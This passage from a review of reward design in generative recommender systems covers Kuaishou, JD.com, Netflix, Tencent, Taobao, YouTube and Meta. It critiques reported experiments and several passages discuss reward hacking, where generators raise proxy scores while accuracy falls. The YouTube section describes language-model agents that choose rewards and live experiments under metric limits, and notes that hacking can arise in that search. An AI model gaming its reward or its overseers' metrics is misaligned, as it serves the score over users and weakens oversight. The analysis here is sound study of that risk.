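GBPO still sharply reduces the probability of a disliked video that the generator is likely to recommend, but it reduces that probability very little once the video has become unlikely. This should also weaken the squeezing effect, although Kuaishou reports no test of that.

### Real watch time can be the wrong target

Kuaishou first tested whether it mattered whose recommendations the feedback came from. Both versions below used the new reward and about the same number of examples. The figures are changes on the main app relative to the first OneRec.

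| Measure | Feedback on the old cascade's videos | With feedback on OneRec's videos too |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Watch time | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

Training the generator only on user feedback about videos the cascade recommended raised watch time but lowered views, likes and comments. Adding feedback on videos the generator itself recommended reversed all three declines. This is good evidence that a generator learns more when its training data includes reactions to its own recommendations.

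Kuaishou's engineers say that rewards from real feedback can avoid reward hacking. Their next test compared the two kinds of reward in the same new architecture, again using the first OneRec as the baseline.

| Measure, main app | Reward model | Real feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Follows | +7.27% | +2.01% | +8.46% |
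| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |

The reward based on real feedback did better than the reward model by 0.03 percentage points on time spent in the app, but much worse on every other metric in the table. Kuaishou's engineers explain that the reward model combines many objectives, while the new reward comes mostly from watch time. If likes and follows are better signs of approval than time spent, the reward model produced the better feed, even though it was supposed to be vulnerable to hacking.

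Real feedback stops a recommender from exploiting errors in predicting whether the user watched, because no prediction is needed. The recommender can still exploit the reward by raising watch time without raising satisfaction, as with the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

For its main live test, Kuaishou used real feedback alone, to keep the system simple. Over a week, with a larger model, time in the app rose by 0.47 percent on the main app and 0.74 percent on Lite. The company's seven-day retention measure rose by only 0.07 and 0.03 percent, respectively. The engineers acknowledge that the link between watch time and long-term value is a rule they wrote, not something the model learned.

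When the new system answered every request for a separate group of users, likes rose by 15 percent and comments by 29 percent on the main app. But views of "cold-start" videos, which are too new to have much of a record, fell by 45 percent on the main app and 37 percent on Lite. Cluster density, a measure that Kuaishou lists as a concern but doesn't define, rose by 12 and 8 percent. The reward is a plausible cause of the fall in cold-start views, since a video that nobody has watched can't earn a reward based on watching. But the test also changed the architecture, so the reward may not be the cause. The fall hurts new creators, and viewers' feedback wouldn't record that harm.

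### Proxy scores that rise while accuracy falls

A platform can also avoid a learned scorer by checking each output against a known fact. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ReRe, a language model that reads the titles of items a person has bought or reviewed and writes the title of the next one. A filter allows only real titles. For each user, the model writes 16 candidates, and a rule gives a reward of 1 to the item the person chose next and 0 to the rest.

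This rule treats all wrong answers alike, so ReRe adds a penalty that is larger for wrong answers the model rates as more probable. If the model writes four candidates and the right one is the third most probable, the wrong ones in first, second and fourth place get −0.49, −0.31 and −0.21.

Tan and colleagues compared these rewards with two proxies. One was how close in meaning a candidate's title was to the right item's title. The other was the score an older recommender, SASRec, gave the candidate. The table shows how often the right item appeared in the top ten on two sets of Amazon reviews.

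| Reward used in training | Industrial products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Rule plus penalty for confident mistakes | 17.07% | 11.25% |
| Rule alone | 17.05% | 10.86% |
| Similarity of meaning | 5.87% | 5.56% |
| SASRec's score | 8.89% | 4.37% |
| SASRec itself, for comparison | 10.88% | 5.81% |

During training, both proxy scores kept rising while ranking accuracy fell. The generator trained on SASRec's scores ended up less accurate than SASRec itself on both datasets.

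The comparison favours the rule because it rewards exactly what the test counts. Someone who bought one drill bit might have been just as happy with a nearly identical one, but the test gives no credit for recommending it, although the similarity reward would. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 17 to 6 percent.

A more serious weakness is that the rule again trains the generator to imitate past choices. If no runner in the logs chose a saucepan, ReRe gives the saucepan a zero for every runner, plus a penalty that grows with the generator's confidence in suggesting it. The rule is hard to exploit because it rewards only choices already in the logs. Tan and colleagues tested it only on past data.

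### A gate in front of the reward model

JD.com's engineers kept a reward model but restricted its influence. *GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that proposes candidates for the home page of the company's shopping app. The generator is unrelated to Netflix's ranking model of the same name. Clicks were too rare to guide reinforcement learning, so a learned reward model gives every candidate a preference score between 0 and 1. A gate then sets the reward to zero if the candidate's relevance falls below a small threshold. Any product the user clicked or bought gets the highest reward in its group, so the reward model can't penalize it by mistake.

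| Candidate for a runner | Preference score | Passes the gate | User clicked | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper pan set | 0.8 | No | No | 0 |
| Road shoes | 0.6 | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Trail shoes | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | 0.6 |
| Running socks | 0.3 | Yes | No | 0.3 |

The usual next-token loss on real clicks and purchases continues alongside this. Zou and colleagues tested the parts separately.

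| Training | Right item in top 50 | Preference score of top output | Invalid IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.9% | 0.103 | 5.0% |
| GRPO with gate | 72.5% | 0.118 | 6.0% |
| GRPO with gate and supervised loss | 74.4% | 0.121 | 2.7% |
| GRPO with supervised loss, no gate | 70.2% | 0.107 | 2.0% |

Without the gate, the preference score rose by about 4 percent over supervised training while accuracy fell. Zou and colleagues call this a clear sign of reward hacking. But a generator free to exploit the scorer should reach higher scores than one held back by a gate, and this one reached lower scores. The gate clearly helped, though perhaps by making training work better in general rather than by blocking an exploit.

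In a month-long live test, the supervised generator raised clicks by 8.5 percent and transactions by 7.3 percent over the existing system. Adding reinforcement learning brought the gains to 9.5 and 8.7 percent, so most of the benefit came from the supervised generator. Less popular products got 10 percent more exposure and 16 percent more clicks, whereas new videos lost views under OneRec-V2.

The gate does not correct the reward model's errors in scoring relevant products. If the reward model overrates expensive running shoes, the relevant ones still pass the gate, and the generator learns to recommend them.

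### Credit for each part of an ID

GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. This suits semantic IDs poorly because their first tokens determine the broad category and later tokens determine the details. *OneSearch-V2* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the advantage across tokens for product search at Kuaishou.

Suppose a customer in the four-product shop buys the saucepan, B2, and the generator has written all four IDs. Ordinary GRPO with an exact-match reward penalizes the frying pan, B1, as much as the trail shoes, A1, even though B1 is in the right category. OneSearch-V2 compares the outputs position by position and uses a gate to reduce a token's training signal when the tokens before it are wrong. It also has a reward for the whole item, which the table omits.

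| Output | GRPO, first token | GRPO, second token | Position-based, first token | Position-based, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 (saucepan) | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1 | +1 |
| B1 (frying pan) | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1 | −1 |
| A2 (road shoes) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |
| A1 (trail shoes) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |

The position-based method rewards the frying pan for being cookware and corrects only its second token. For the shoes, it corrects the category and ignores the remaining tokens, because choosing well within the wrong category doesn't help.

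The whole-item reward is the sum of a relevance grade from 0 to 3, the product's observed click rate, and a bonus if the customer clicked or bought it. This removes the model that predicted preferences, but the relevance grade comes from Kuaishou's existing relevance system, which can also be wrong. The engineers' claim that they have done away with a separate reward model is therefore only partly true.

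Position-based credit made little difference offline. The product a customer bought appeared in the top ten in 22.65 percent of cases, up from 22.48 percent with ordinary GRPO. For clicked products, the rate was 24.98 percent, below the 25.38 percent with the previous reward system. Kuaishou therefore combined the new method with preference tuning on real search logs, and the combination beat both.

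In live tests, the new search system raised orders by 1.57 percent without this alignment stage and 2.11 percent with it. Human judges graded the relevance of 3,200 pairs of queries and products, and their grades rose by 1.01 percent without the stage and 1.65 percent with it. These grades are valuable because they don't depend on clicks, which the reward already counts.

### Telling the generator which behaviour to aim for

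In all these systems, the reward is applied to a generator whose input doesn't indicate whether the platform wants a click or a purchase. A ranking model can reorder the generator's candidates, but it can't add a product that isn't among them. When Tang and colleagues reordered a generator's 512 candidates by predicted behaviour, the right product came first in 4.88 percent of cases, up from 4.11 percent, but the share of cases in which it was among the 512 did not change.

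OxygenREC-v2, a system at JD.com, includes the desired user behaviour in the generator's input. Each training example is labelled to show whether the user clicked the product, added it to the basket or ordered it. The model receives this label before it generates the first token of the product's ID. At serving time the user has not acted yet, so the platform supplies the label that suits its goal for that page.

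The generator responds to the label. With the correct label, its 512 candidates included 53.0 percent of the products that people ordered and 43.0 percent of those they clicked. When the researchers set the label to "order" for everyone, the share of ordered products stayed the same and the share of clicked products fell to 34.5 percent.

Further training also works without a reward model. The generator writes several lists, a rule scores each by how many ID tokens match what the user actually chose, and training reinforces only the best list. Because exact matches are rare, the generator also learns from a "teacher", which is the same model with up to two of the user's later clicks or purchases added to its input. This extra information can improve the teacher's probabilities for each token, and the generator learns to imitate them without seeing the later actions. Imitating the teacher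 only on the 20 percent of tokens where it was most certain and the 20 percent where it was least certain worked better than imitating it on every token.

| Version | Right product first | Right product in top 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 4.62% | 43.24% |
| Previous model, trained with a reward model | 5.54% | 43.09% |
| New system, supervised training only | 5.52% | 43.65% |
| New system, full training | 5.64% | 44.14% |

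The reward model improved the results at the top of the list but slightly narrowed the range of items the generator could find. The new system improved both, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the version with the reward model lacked the behaviour label. Supervised training also accounts for most of the improvement in the first-ranked result.

The live results are similar. The behaviour label and training on whole lists together raised the conversion rate by 1.6 to 4.4 percent on five parts of JD.com's service. All five gains were statistically significant, and the click rate barely changed. JD.com tested the new reward and the teacher on only one page. The value of sales there rose by 4.3 percent, but this is weak evidence because the result only narrowly met the usual threshold for significance and was one of 18 in the table. The conversion rate on that page did not change significantly.

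### Points for notifications

People have to tap a notification before they see the video, so notifications are especially prone to clickbait. Kuaishou's notification generator originally learned from taps alone. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a reward based on what people do in the app after tapping. Each video they watch in that session receives points from a fixed table.

| What the user does | Points |
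|---|---|
| Plays the video long enough to count as valid | +2 |
| Opens the creator's profile | +2 |
| Lingers in the comments | +2 |
| Likes, follows, shares or comments | +1 each |
| Leaves after a short play | −2 |
| Presses dislike | −5 |
| Reports the video | −10 |

Outsiders can read and criticise these numbers, whereas the first OneRec combined its predictions in an undisclosed way. The generator also has no learned scorer to exploit. But the table relies on strong assumptions about what actions mean. One report cancels five valid plays, and lingering in the comments counts for twice as much as a like. Someone who watches a video, reads an infuriating argument in the comments and joins in adds five points to the video's score. If they then press dislike, the total is zero.

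The points are also the same for every user. Some users report anything they find tasteless, while others have never reported anything, so using the same points for every report gives the first group far more influence over what counts as bad.

As in GRPO, training uses each video's advantage over the rest of its group, which here is the session. The generator therefore learns only which videos did better than others in the same session, even though the table appears to score them on an absolute scale. If a user abandons one video (−2) and dislikes the other (−5) in a two-video session, the advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes the abandoned video more likely. If the two videos score 5 and 2 instead, the second gets −1, although the user watched it properly.

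When Kuaishou added this reward, the rate of complete plays rose by 0.90 percent, likes by 0.75 percent and shares by 7.57 percent. The gain in daily active users over the old notification system grew from 0.126 to 0.153 percent. Accuracy at predicting which video people would tap barely fell. Giving more weight to videos with long watch times, by contrast, had reduced that accuracy from 39.6 to 33.9 percent.

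None of the published results count dislikes, reports or people who turned notifications off. The reward has the same gap because it begins with a tap. It doesn't penalize a notification that interrupts someone and goes unopened, or one that makes them turn notifications off. A table could include such a penalty, but Liang and colleagues don't include one.

### Relevance, plus one

During a shopping festival on 18 March, Kuaishou wanted to give new merchants more exposure in its product search. Its engineers raised the relevance reward for those merchants' products by 1, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 3, and the products moved up the results. The engineers offer this as an example of how flexible their rewards are.

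The generator learned exactly what its reward specified. No prediction had failed, and the generator hadn't exploited anything, but the part of the reward called relevance now also measured whether the company wanted to help the seller. Helping new merchants may well be a good idea, but a customer who searches for a saucepan can't tell that the order of the results partly reflects that goal.

Real feedback, gates and exact checks all reduce errors in predicting what people will do, but they don't determine whether a platform should aim for more viewing, more orders or more exposure for new shops. Users affect these rewards when they type a query or press dislike, but the platform decides how many points each action is worth.

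## 2026: business goals inside the generator

Kuaishou built a commercial priority into its training reward by adding a point to new merchants' relevance scores. By 2026, engineers had found several other ways to build in such priorities. They weight the training examples, let one training signal overrule another, give each goal its own part of the model, or steer the finished model while it generates. The choice of method affects how easily a company can change its priorities later. Whether anyone would notice harm to users depends on what the company measures, because a test that counts only viewing and sales records a regretted purchase as a success.

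### Weighted examples at Netflix

*GenRec: An LLM-Backed Recommendation Ranker at Netflix* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained with a loss that reflects Netflix's priorities. The model reads a member's viewing history as text and ranks the company's films, series, games, live events and podcasts. It scores the whole catalogue in a single pass because producing recommendations token by token would cost too much at Netflix's scale, so it isn't a generative recommender in the strict sense.

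A model trained on raw viewing data might favour binge-watching over discovery, or videos over games. Netflix therefore gives each training example a weight, which it calculates from the outputs of several reward models:

ranking loss = sum over examples of weight × [ −log P(title the member chose) ]

Suppose 100 members have the same history, and 70 then play a reality series while 30 play a film. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives the series a probability of 0.70 and the film 0.30. If each example of the film counts three times as much, the best probabilities become 70/160, or 0.44, for the series and 90/160, or 0.56, for the film. The film now ranks first, although fewer members chose it.

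Some of the reward models estimate long-term satisfaction, giving a higher value to plays associated with return visits, viewing across more of the catalogue, or sustained engagement. Others serve business aims, such as giving games and podcasts enough exposure beside films, or balancing new releases against older titles. Netflix combines everything into one weight, so the film might count three times as much either because it brings members back or because the company wants to promote films.

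Netflix learned its satisfaction proxies from historical data because long-term outcomes are noisy and arrive late. Li, Houthooft and colleagues cite an earlier Netflix framework for the reward models, but they don't report checking the proxies against surveys or cancellations. They also don't compare the ranker with and without the reward weights. All three proxies measure use, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a person can keep returning to a moreish service without any net benefit.

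In a live test, the new ranker served about 10 percent of traffic for four weeks and raised an unnamed core metric by 0.006 percent, which is statistically significant at Netflix's scale. Its final training phase used about one-fortieth as many labelled examples as the old ranker used. If the core metric tracks how many members stay subscribed, it could reflect harm that drives people to cancel, but not harm to those who keep watching.

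### A judge of fit that can't overrule revenue

*S-GRec* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trains a generator that outputs the semantic IDs of ads for WeChat Channels, the short-video feed in its messaging app. One reward is the expected revenue per thousand views, and the other is based on a language model's rating of how well the ad fits the user.

The judge takes the user's age, gender, location and recent activity as input, then scores each ad on four aspects: fit with long-term interests, fit with likely next interests, novelty, and suitability to the time and place. It also sets the weight of each aspect for that user. In one published example, the weights for a 41-year-old mother who works in law are 0.35, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. An ad for a dust mite vacuum cleaner scores 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, for a weighted total of 0.35.

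Tencent trained the judge on labels that a larger language model proposed and people corrected. On 1,000 test examples, the judge's scores matched human scores 87 percent of the time. But to teach it how to weigh the four aspects, annotators judged which of two ads the user was more likely to click. Its measure of a good fit is therefore partly a prediction of clicks, and what a user clicks can differ from what they would be glad to have bought.

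As in GRPO, the system turns each reward into an advantage by comparing an ad with the others generated for the same user. It then combines the two:

final advantage = business advantage + λ × fit advantage

If the two advantages have opposite signs, λ is 0. If they have the same sign, λ is the smaller absolute value divided by the larger.

| Ad | Business advantage | Fit advantage | λ | Final advantage | Plain sum |
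|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.34 | +0.45 | 0.33 | +1.49 | +1.79 |
| 2 | +0.45 | −1.34 | 0 | +0.45 | −0.89 |
| 3 | −0.45 | +1.34 | 0 | −0.45 | +0.89 |
| 4 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.33 | −1.49 | −1.79 |

Training makes Ad 2 more likely because it earns more than average, even though it suits the user worst of the four. It makes Ad 3 less likely, even though that ad suits the user best. A plain sum would have reversed both results. When revenue and fit disagree, revenue determines whether an ad becomes more or less likely. The judge can still affect the order among ads that earn well, because training raises the likelihood of an ad it approves more than that of an equally profitable ad it doesn't approve.

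The two advantages often disagree. In Tencent's live system, they had the same sign 49.8 percent of the time, about what two unrelated signals would produce. The judge also scores only 5 percent of the training examples, to save computing power. Together, these limits mean that it influences only about 2.5 percent of the outputs used in training.

Jiang and colleagues tested the formula's parts on two sets of Amazon reviews, measuring how often the user's actual next product appeared in the top ten.

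| Training signal | Office products | Industrial products |
|---|---|---|
| Business reward only | 16.3% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the raw rewards | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| Sum of the advantages | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| λ without the sign check | 16.9% | 15.9% |
| Full formula | 16.9% | 16.3% |

Adding the raw rewards together ruined the ranking because the judge's scores dominated the other reward. The sign check, which gives revenue priority, helped on industrial products and made no real difference on office products. Amazon's reviews contain no revenue figures, so the "business reward" in this test depended on the product the person chose next. The results are useful evidence about combining two noisy signals, but they can't be used to measure what users lose when revenue comes first.

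In a live test on 5 percent of WeChat Channels' advertising traffic, the value of sales rose by 1.19 percent and the click rate by 1.16 percent, while the dislike rate fell by 2.02 percent. The dislike rate is useful because it could have risen if the new ads had annoyed people. However, it measures reactions to the ad, and someone may like an ad but regret the purchase. Jiang and colleagues do not report data on refunds or complaints, which would come closer to measuring regret.

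### Separate decoders with quotas

Tencent's formula resolves each conflict while training a single shared generator. Kuaishou's *Multi-Decoder OneRec* instead keeps the goals separate by adding a small set of weights for each special goal to a general decoder, the part of the model that generates IDs. Training for one goal changes only that goal's weights, so training the model on what people share can't degrade what it has learned about what they watch.

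Offline tests on data from a short-video platform support this separation. The watch-time decoder alone found 20.4 percent of held-out viewing, weighted by watch time, but only 11.4 percent of liked videos. The general decoder found 19.2 percent of viewing and 13.2 percent of liked videos. All the decoders together found 20.3 and 13.9 percent, with the same total number of candidates.

The platform sets the trade-off by giving each decoder a quota of candidates. In these tests the system generated 512 candidates per request. The general decoder supplied 256, a decoder for long views supplied 86, and decoders for likes and watch time supplied 85 each. The decoders take turns, and none may repeat an ID that an earlier one has used. Without this rule, they duplicated each other so often that only 208 different candidates remained on average.

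A quota is easier to understand than a weight in a sum because 85 places out of 512 means the same thing whatever scale the predictions use. But separate ranking stages still choose which candidates appear in the feed, so any business weights in those stages continue to matter.

Kuaishou deployed the system in Kwai, its app in Brazil, with special decoders for watch time, shares and new videos. The table describes the videos that users saw from each decoder.

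| Decoder | Share of new videos | Views that led to a share | Average watch time, relative to general |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20.8% | 0.46% | 1.00 |
| Shares | 1.1% | 0.77% | 0.53 |
| New videos | 95.5% | 0.26% | 0.46 |
| Watch time | 19.6% | 0.31% | 1.17 |

People shared the share decoder's videos most often but watched them for about half as long as the general decoder's. A platform that wants both sharing and watch time has to decide how many places to give each decoder's videos.

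In a seven-day live test against a single-decoder OneRec, time in the app rose by 0.37 percent and the number of users who returned on the seventh day rose by 0.19 percent. The measure for new videos rose by 2.09 percent, whereas OneRec-V2 had sharply reduced views of such videos. All eleven published results improved, but they cover only usage, return visits, interactions and new videos, not dislikes, reports or survey answers. The number of devices that posted comments rose by 0.52 percent, which could reflect livelier conversations or more arguments.

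Kuaishou could in principle add a decoder and a quota for videos that users called satisfying, since a new goal doesn't disturb the existing ones. But its survey answers may be too sparse for this, and extra decoders add a lot of computation. Generation with three special decoders took 2.2 times as much computation as with the general decoder alone.

### Steering the model as it generates

Engineers can change a quota without retraining, but only for goals that already have a decoder. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, describe a method for Kuaishou's live streams that leaves the generator as it is and changes how the system picks each token:

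score of a token = log P + R/β

P is the generator's probability for the token. A small reward model predicts r, the chance of a desired action, such as a click, if the ID continues with that token. R is the log-odds of that action, log( r/(1 − r) ). β controls how closely the result follows the generator.

The rule makes each token's new probability proportional to P × exp(R/β), the same form used in deriving DPO. DPO trains a model towards such probabilities, whereas this method computes the scores during generation.

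In the four-product shop, say the generator gives the next ID a 0.6 chance of starting with B (cookware) and a 0.4 chance of A (shoes). The shop wants purchases, and its reward model predicts a 0.5 chance of a purchase for shoes and 0.2 for cookware. R is then 0 for A and −1.39 for B.

| β | Probability of shoes | Probability of cookware |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
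| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Shoes overtake cookware once β falls below about 3.4. Timing also matters, because a search that kept only the most probable first token would have dropped all shoes at that step, and no later ranking stage could have brought them back.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models for four actions and one for a weighted combination of them. The table shows how much the predicted rate of each action changed among the generated candidates.

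| Goal during generation | Clicks | Long views | Follows | Gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | +3.2% | +2.9% | +1.1% | +1.3% |
| Long views | +2.6% | +4.5% | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| Follows | +0.4% | +1.7% | +2.8% | +2.6% |
| Gifts | −0.6% | −0.1% | +1.7% | +5.7% |
| Weighted combination | +0.9% | +0.2% | +0.8% | +4.5% |

Viewers pay for the gifts they send to streamers. Steering towards gifts raised the predicted gift rate the most, but it made the candidates slightly less attractive to click on. The weighted combination avoided that drop. Its business weights are part of the reward model's training loss.

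These figures are predictions. The two-week live test used only the click version, because clicks are frequent enough to predict reliably. The click rate rose by 0.39 percent, watch time by 0.69 percent and the number of views by 0.35 percent. None of these metrics shows whether people regretted what they watched. Yang and colleagues report no live test of steering towards gifts, where a viewer's overspending would count as a success.

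Kuaishou can change its priorities more easily than Netflix or Tencent, which have to retrain after altering a weight. If it has a reward model for each goal, it can switch from clicks to gifts between two requests. A platform could use this flexibility to let each user choose a goal, or to favour gifts for one evening without leaving a record in the generator.

### Hand-set weights in a list reward

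The reward in the live-stream system applies to one item at a time. Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, designed one for a whole list. They work at Intuit Credit Karma, a personal-finance company, and their generator puts an existing set of candidates in order. Its reward is

list reward = sum over positions of (chance of reaching the position) × (value of the item there)

An item's value is the old weighted sum of predicted outcomes, such as watch time or likes, with a business weight on each. To estimate the chance that a user reaches a position, the model predicts how likely the user is to leave at each earlier one. If the chance of leaving is 0.4 at the first position and 0.5 at the second, the chance of reaching the third is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

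Suppose a shop lists two pans, and 60 percent of customers look at the second one. The frying pan has a predicted value of 0.4 for clicks and 0.1 for profit, and the saucepan has 0.3 for both.

| Order | Reward for clicks only | Reward with equal weight on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Frying pan, saucepan | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.86 |
| Saucepan, frying pan | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54 | 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.90 |

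The weight on profit alone decides which pan comes first.

This reward also favours lists that keep people scrolling. If 90 percent of customers looked at the second pan, the first list's reward for clicks would rise from 0.58 to 0.67. A customer who found the right pan at once and left would lower the list's reward, even though the list had met that customer's need.

Yan and Li's model learns the exit rates, the item values and how to balance the different losses during training, but people still set the business weights by hand. In the experiments, watch time, likes, follows and comments had equal weights, so the results don't show what the weights should be.

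During training, ReAlign compares lists more sharply when their rewards differ more, unlike the DPO that Kuaishou used in February 2025. Yan and Li describe GR4AD, a large advertising generator whose version of DPO gives weight to ranking quality and accounts for more than short-term clicks.

On public data from Kuaishou, ReAlign scored 0.855 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 0.845 for the best earlier method. Both of its tests were offline, so no user saw its lists and harm could not have appeared in the results.

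### A language model that writes the weights

The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model that Taobao uses to write settings for its shopping app's cascade, separately for each user. The settings determine where candidates come from, how many each source supplies, which prediction models run, and how much weight clicks, purchases and price get. The cascade still finds and orders the products, and the language model doesn't generate any itself.

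Taobao limits what the model can change. The number of candidates from each source must stay within 20 percent of the default, and a weight can move by at most 0.30 in either direction. To pick good examples for early training, engineers run different settings and give each resulting list a business score:

business score = 0.75 × hit rate + 0.15 × ranking quality + 0.10 × sales value

The hit rate measures how well the top ten products cover what the user clicked, added to the basket or bought anywhere on the platform over the next two days. Ranking quality is higher when those products are near the top. The sales term converts the value of matching purchases into a percentile between 0 and 1.

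Suppose two lists each have a ranking quality of 0.5. The first has a hit rate of 0.8 and a sales value of 0.2, and the second has a hit rate of 0.6 and a sales value of 0.9. The first scores 0.695 and the second 0.615, even though the purchases the first matched were worth much less. Sales get more emphasis later in training. The next stage compares settings mainly by purchases, and the last stage uses predictions of clicks, purchases and sales value, with weights that Taobao doesn't publish.

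Engineers also include plain-language advice in the model's prompt. They give default settings, sensible ranges and tips, such as raising the weight on purchases for someone who seems ready to buy, or lowering the weight on price for someone using coupons. To measure the advice's effect, Taobao compared an early version of the model with and without it. The figures are changes from the old system.

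| Part of Taobao | Expert advice | Share of users who bought | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baiyibutie (subsidised products) | No | −5.44% | +0.39% |
| Baiyibutie | Yes | +1.57% | +1.76% |
| Miaosha (flash sales) | No | −27.00% | −21.23% |
| Miaosha | Yes | +0.20% | +2.40% |

With or without the advice, more than 99 percent of requests had settings that passed the automatic checks, so settings can pass and still lose a fifth of sales. Taobao gives no margins of error for this comparison, so the small gains are uncertain, but the drop in flash sales is too large to dismiss. A few paragraphs of business advice raised sales there more than all the later training did.

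After full training, Taobao ran two-week tests on 5 percent of traffic. The last column below comes from dividing the change in sales by the change in buyers, which assumes that both groups had the same number of visitors.

| Part of Taobao | Share of users who bought | Sales value | Implied sales per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baiyibutie | +5.22% | +7.34% | +2.0% |
| Miaosha | +3.88% | +4.83% | +0.9% |
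| ShangouPostPay (shown after payment) | +2.24% | +7.17% | +4.8% |

More people bought something, and the average buyer spent more, though the sales figure for ShangouPostPay has a wide margin of error. Customers may have found more of what they needed, or the system may have steered them towards more expensive products. Figures for returns and complaints would help distinguish between these explanations, but Taobao reports neither.

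About a fifth of requests go through a simpler pipeline with only retrieval and ranking. The language model selects it for users who seem to have come only for a promotion or to be on their way elsewhere. This saves computing power, but the published averages combine all users, so they can't show whether these users got worse recommendations.

### Language models that propose the reward

At YouTube, language models propose changes to the reward itself. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that do work previously left to engineers. An offline agent suggests changes to a ranking model, writes the code and tests it on logged data. An online agent ranks the proposed changes, decides which to try on real users and stops experiments that look unpromising.

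Wang and colleagues divide the problem into two levels. At the lower level, ordinary training fits the ranking model to a given reward. At the upper level, the agents search for the reward, model structure and training settings that produce the best live results. The upper level is much slower because each live experiment takes days or weeks and its results are noisy.

To invent a reward, the offline agent first searches user logs for patterns. For example, it can check the hypothesis that shared videos lead to more watch time by comparing shared videos with the rest. This comparison can't establish that sharing causes the viewing, because people may share videos they have already watched to the end.

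The agent also can't compare rewards by their training loss, because halving every reward would cut a squared-error loss to a quarter without improving the recommendations. The agent uses other offline measures to choose candidates, and the online agent then relies on live results.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do better on a poorly defined reward while users become less satisfied. Their main protection against this is a list of live metrics with limits that the online agent must respect. One limit in the prompt allows a metric to rise by no more than 1 percent. The published prompt template replaces the metrics' names with numbers, so a reader can't tell from it whether the limits concern dislikes, survey answers or something else.

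The choice of metrics matters more when agents can test many rewards. If the agents keep the rewards with the best live metrics, some will have scored well by chance, and others may raise the metrics in ways that don't help users. Reward hacking then happens in the search for a reward rather than in the ranking model. Engineers would have a better chance of detecting it if they surveyed users regularly and kept the results out of the agents' decisions.

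## December 2025 to November 2026: users tell the feed what they want

In the systems described so far, users influence a feed mostly through what they do. Someone who wants less gossip has to stop watching gossip, which is hard while the feed keeps showing it. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Meta gave people on Instagram, Threads and Facebook a way to say in their own words what they want to see more or less of.

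Feeds had offered buttons for this purpose for years, with disappointing results. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation published a study of YouTube's buttons by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, subtitled "Investigating YouTube's ineffective user controls". *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites Mozilla's research as evidence that such buttons often do little when people press them, and Cunningham and colleagues' industry workshop as evidence that people rarely press them.

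Users can also be more specific in a sentence than with a button. Pressing "show less" on a clip about a singer's court case doesn't indicate whether the user is tired of the singer, of court cases or of the presenter's tone.

### A written request as a term in the score

Carroll and colleagues add one term to the old weighted sum:

score = score from predicted behaviour + w × match with the request

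The match is an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with an item, given what they wrote. A large language model can judge this well, but it would have to judge every item for every request, and a large platform has billions of items. CTRL-Rec therefore trains a cheaper substitute:

1. A language model invents requests that users of a film site might make, from "older films" to complicated combinations of wishes.
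2. Another language model scores how well randomly chosen films fit each request. This produced 220,000 training examples.
3. Two smaller networks learn to reproduce those scores. One converts the request into a list of numbers and the other does the same for each film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted match.

The platform can compute the films' numbers in advance, so a new request needs only one pass through the first network. This takes little enough computation to use in the retrieval stage, where the platform can use the request to find films it would never have suggested from the user's history.

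Adding the two scores directly worked poorly, probably because their values are distributed very differently. Carroll and colleagues instead ranked all films twice, once by behaviour and once by match, and took a weighted average of the two ranks. In their user study, the request had a weight of 0.995. History can still affect the order because ranks in a catalogue of tens of thousands of films can be very large. Suppose one film ranks first for the request and 10,000th for the user's history, while another ranks 40th for the request and first for history. If history gets the remaining weight of 0.005, their combined ranks are 51.0 and 39.8, so the second film is placed higher.

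In the study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd looked for films they wanted to see. Each spent eight minutes using only genre and decade filters and eight minutes using the filters plus written requests.

| Measure | Filters only | With written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
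| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improved control without reducing engagement, but a sample of 19 could easily miss a modest drop. Film enthusiasts choosing something to watch also have a clearer purpose than most people scrolling through a feed. The study couldn't show whether anyone would still write requests after a month.

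### The launches at Meta

Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, shows people an AI-written summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them type in changes. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), the feature launched for Reels in the United States on 10 December 2025. It reached the Explore page on 15 April 2026 and the main feed on 10 June. A post that appears because of a listed interest can carry a label such as "From Running".

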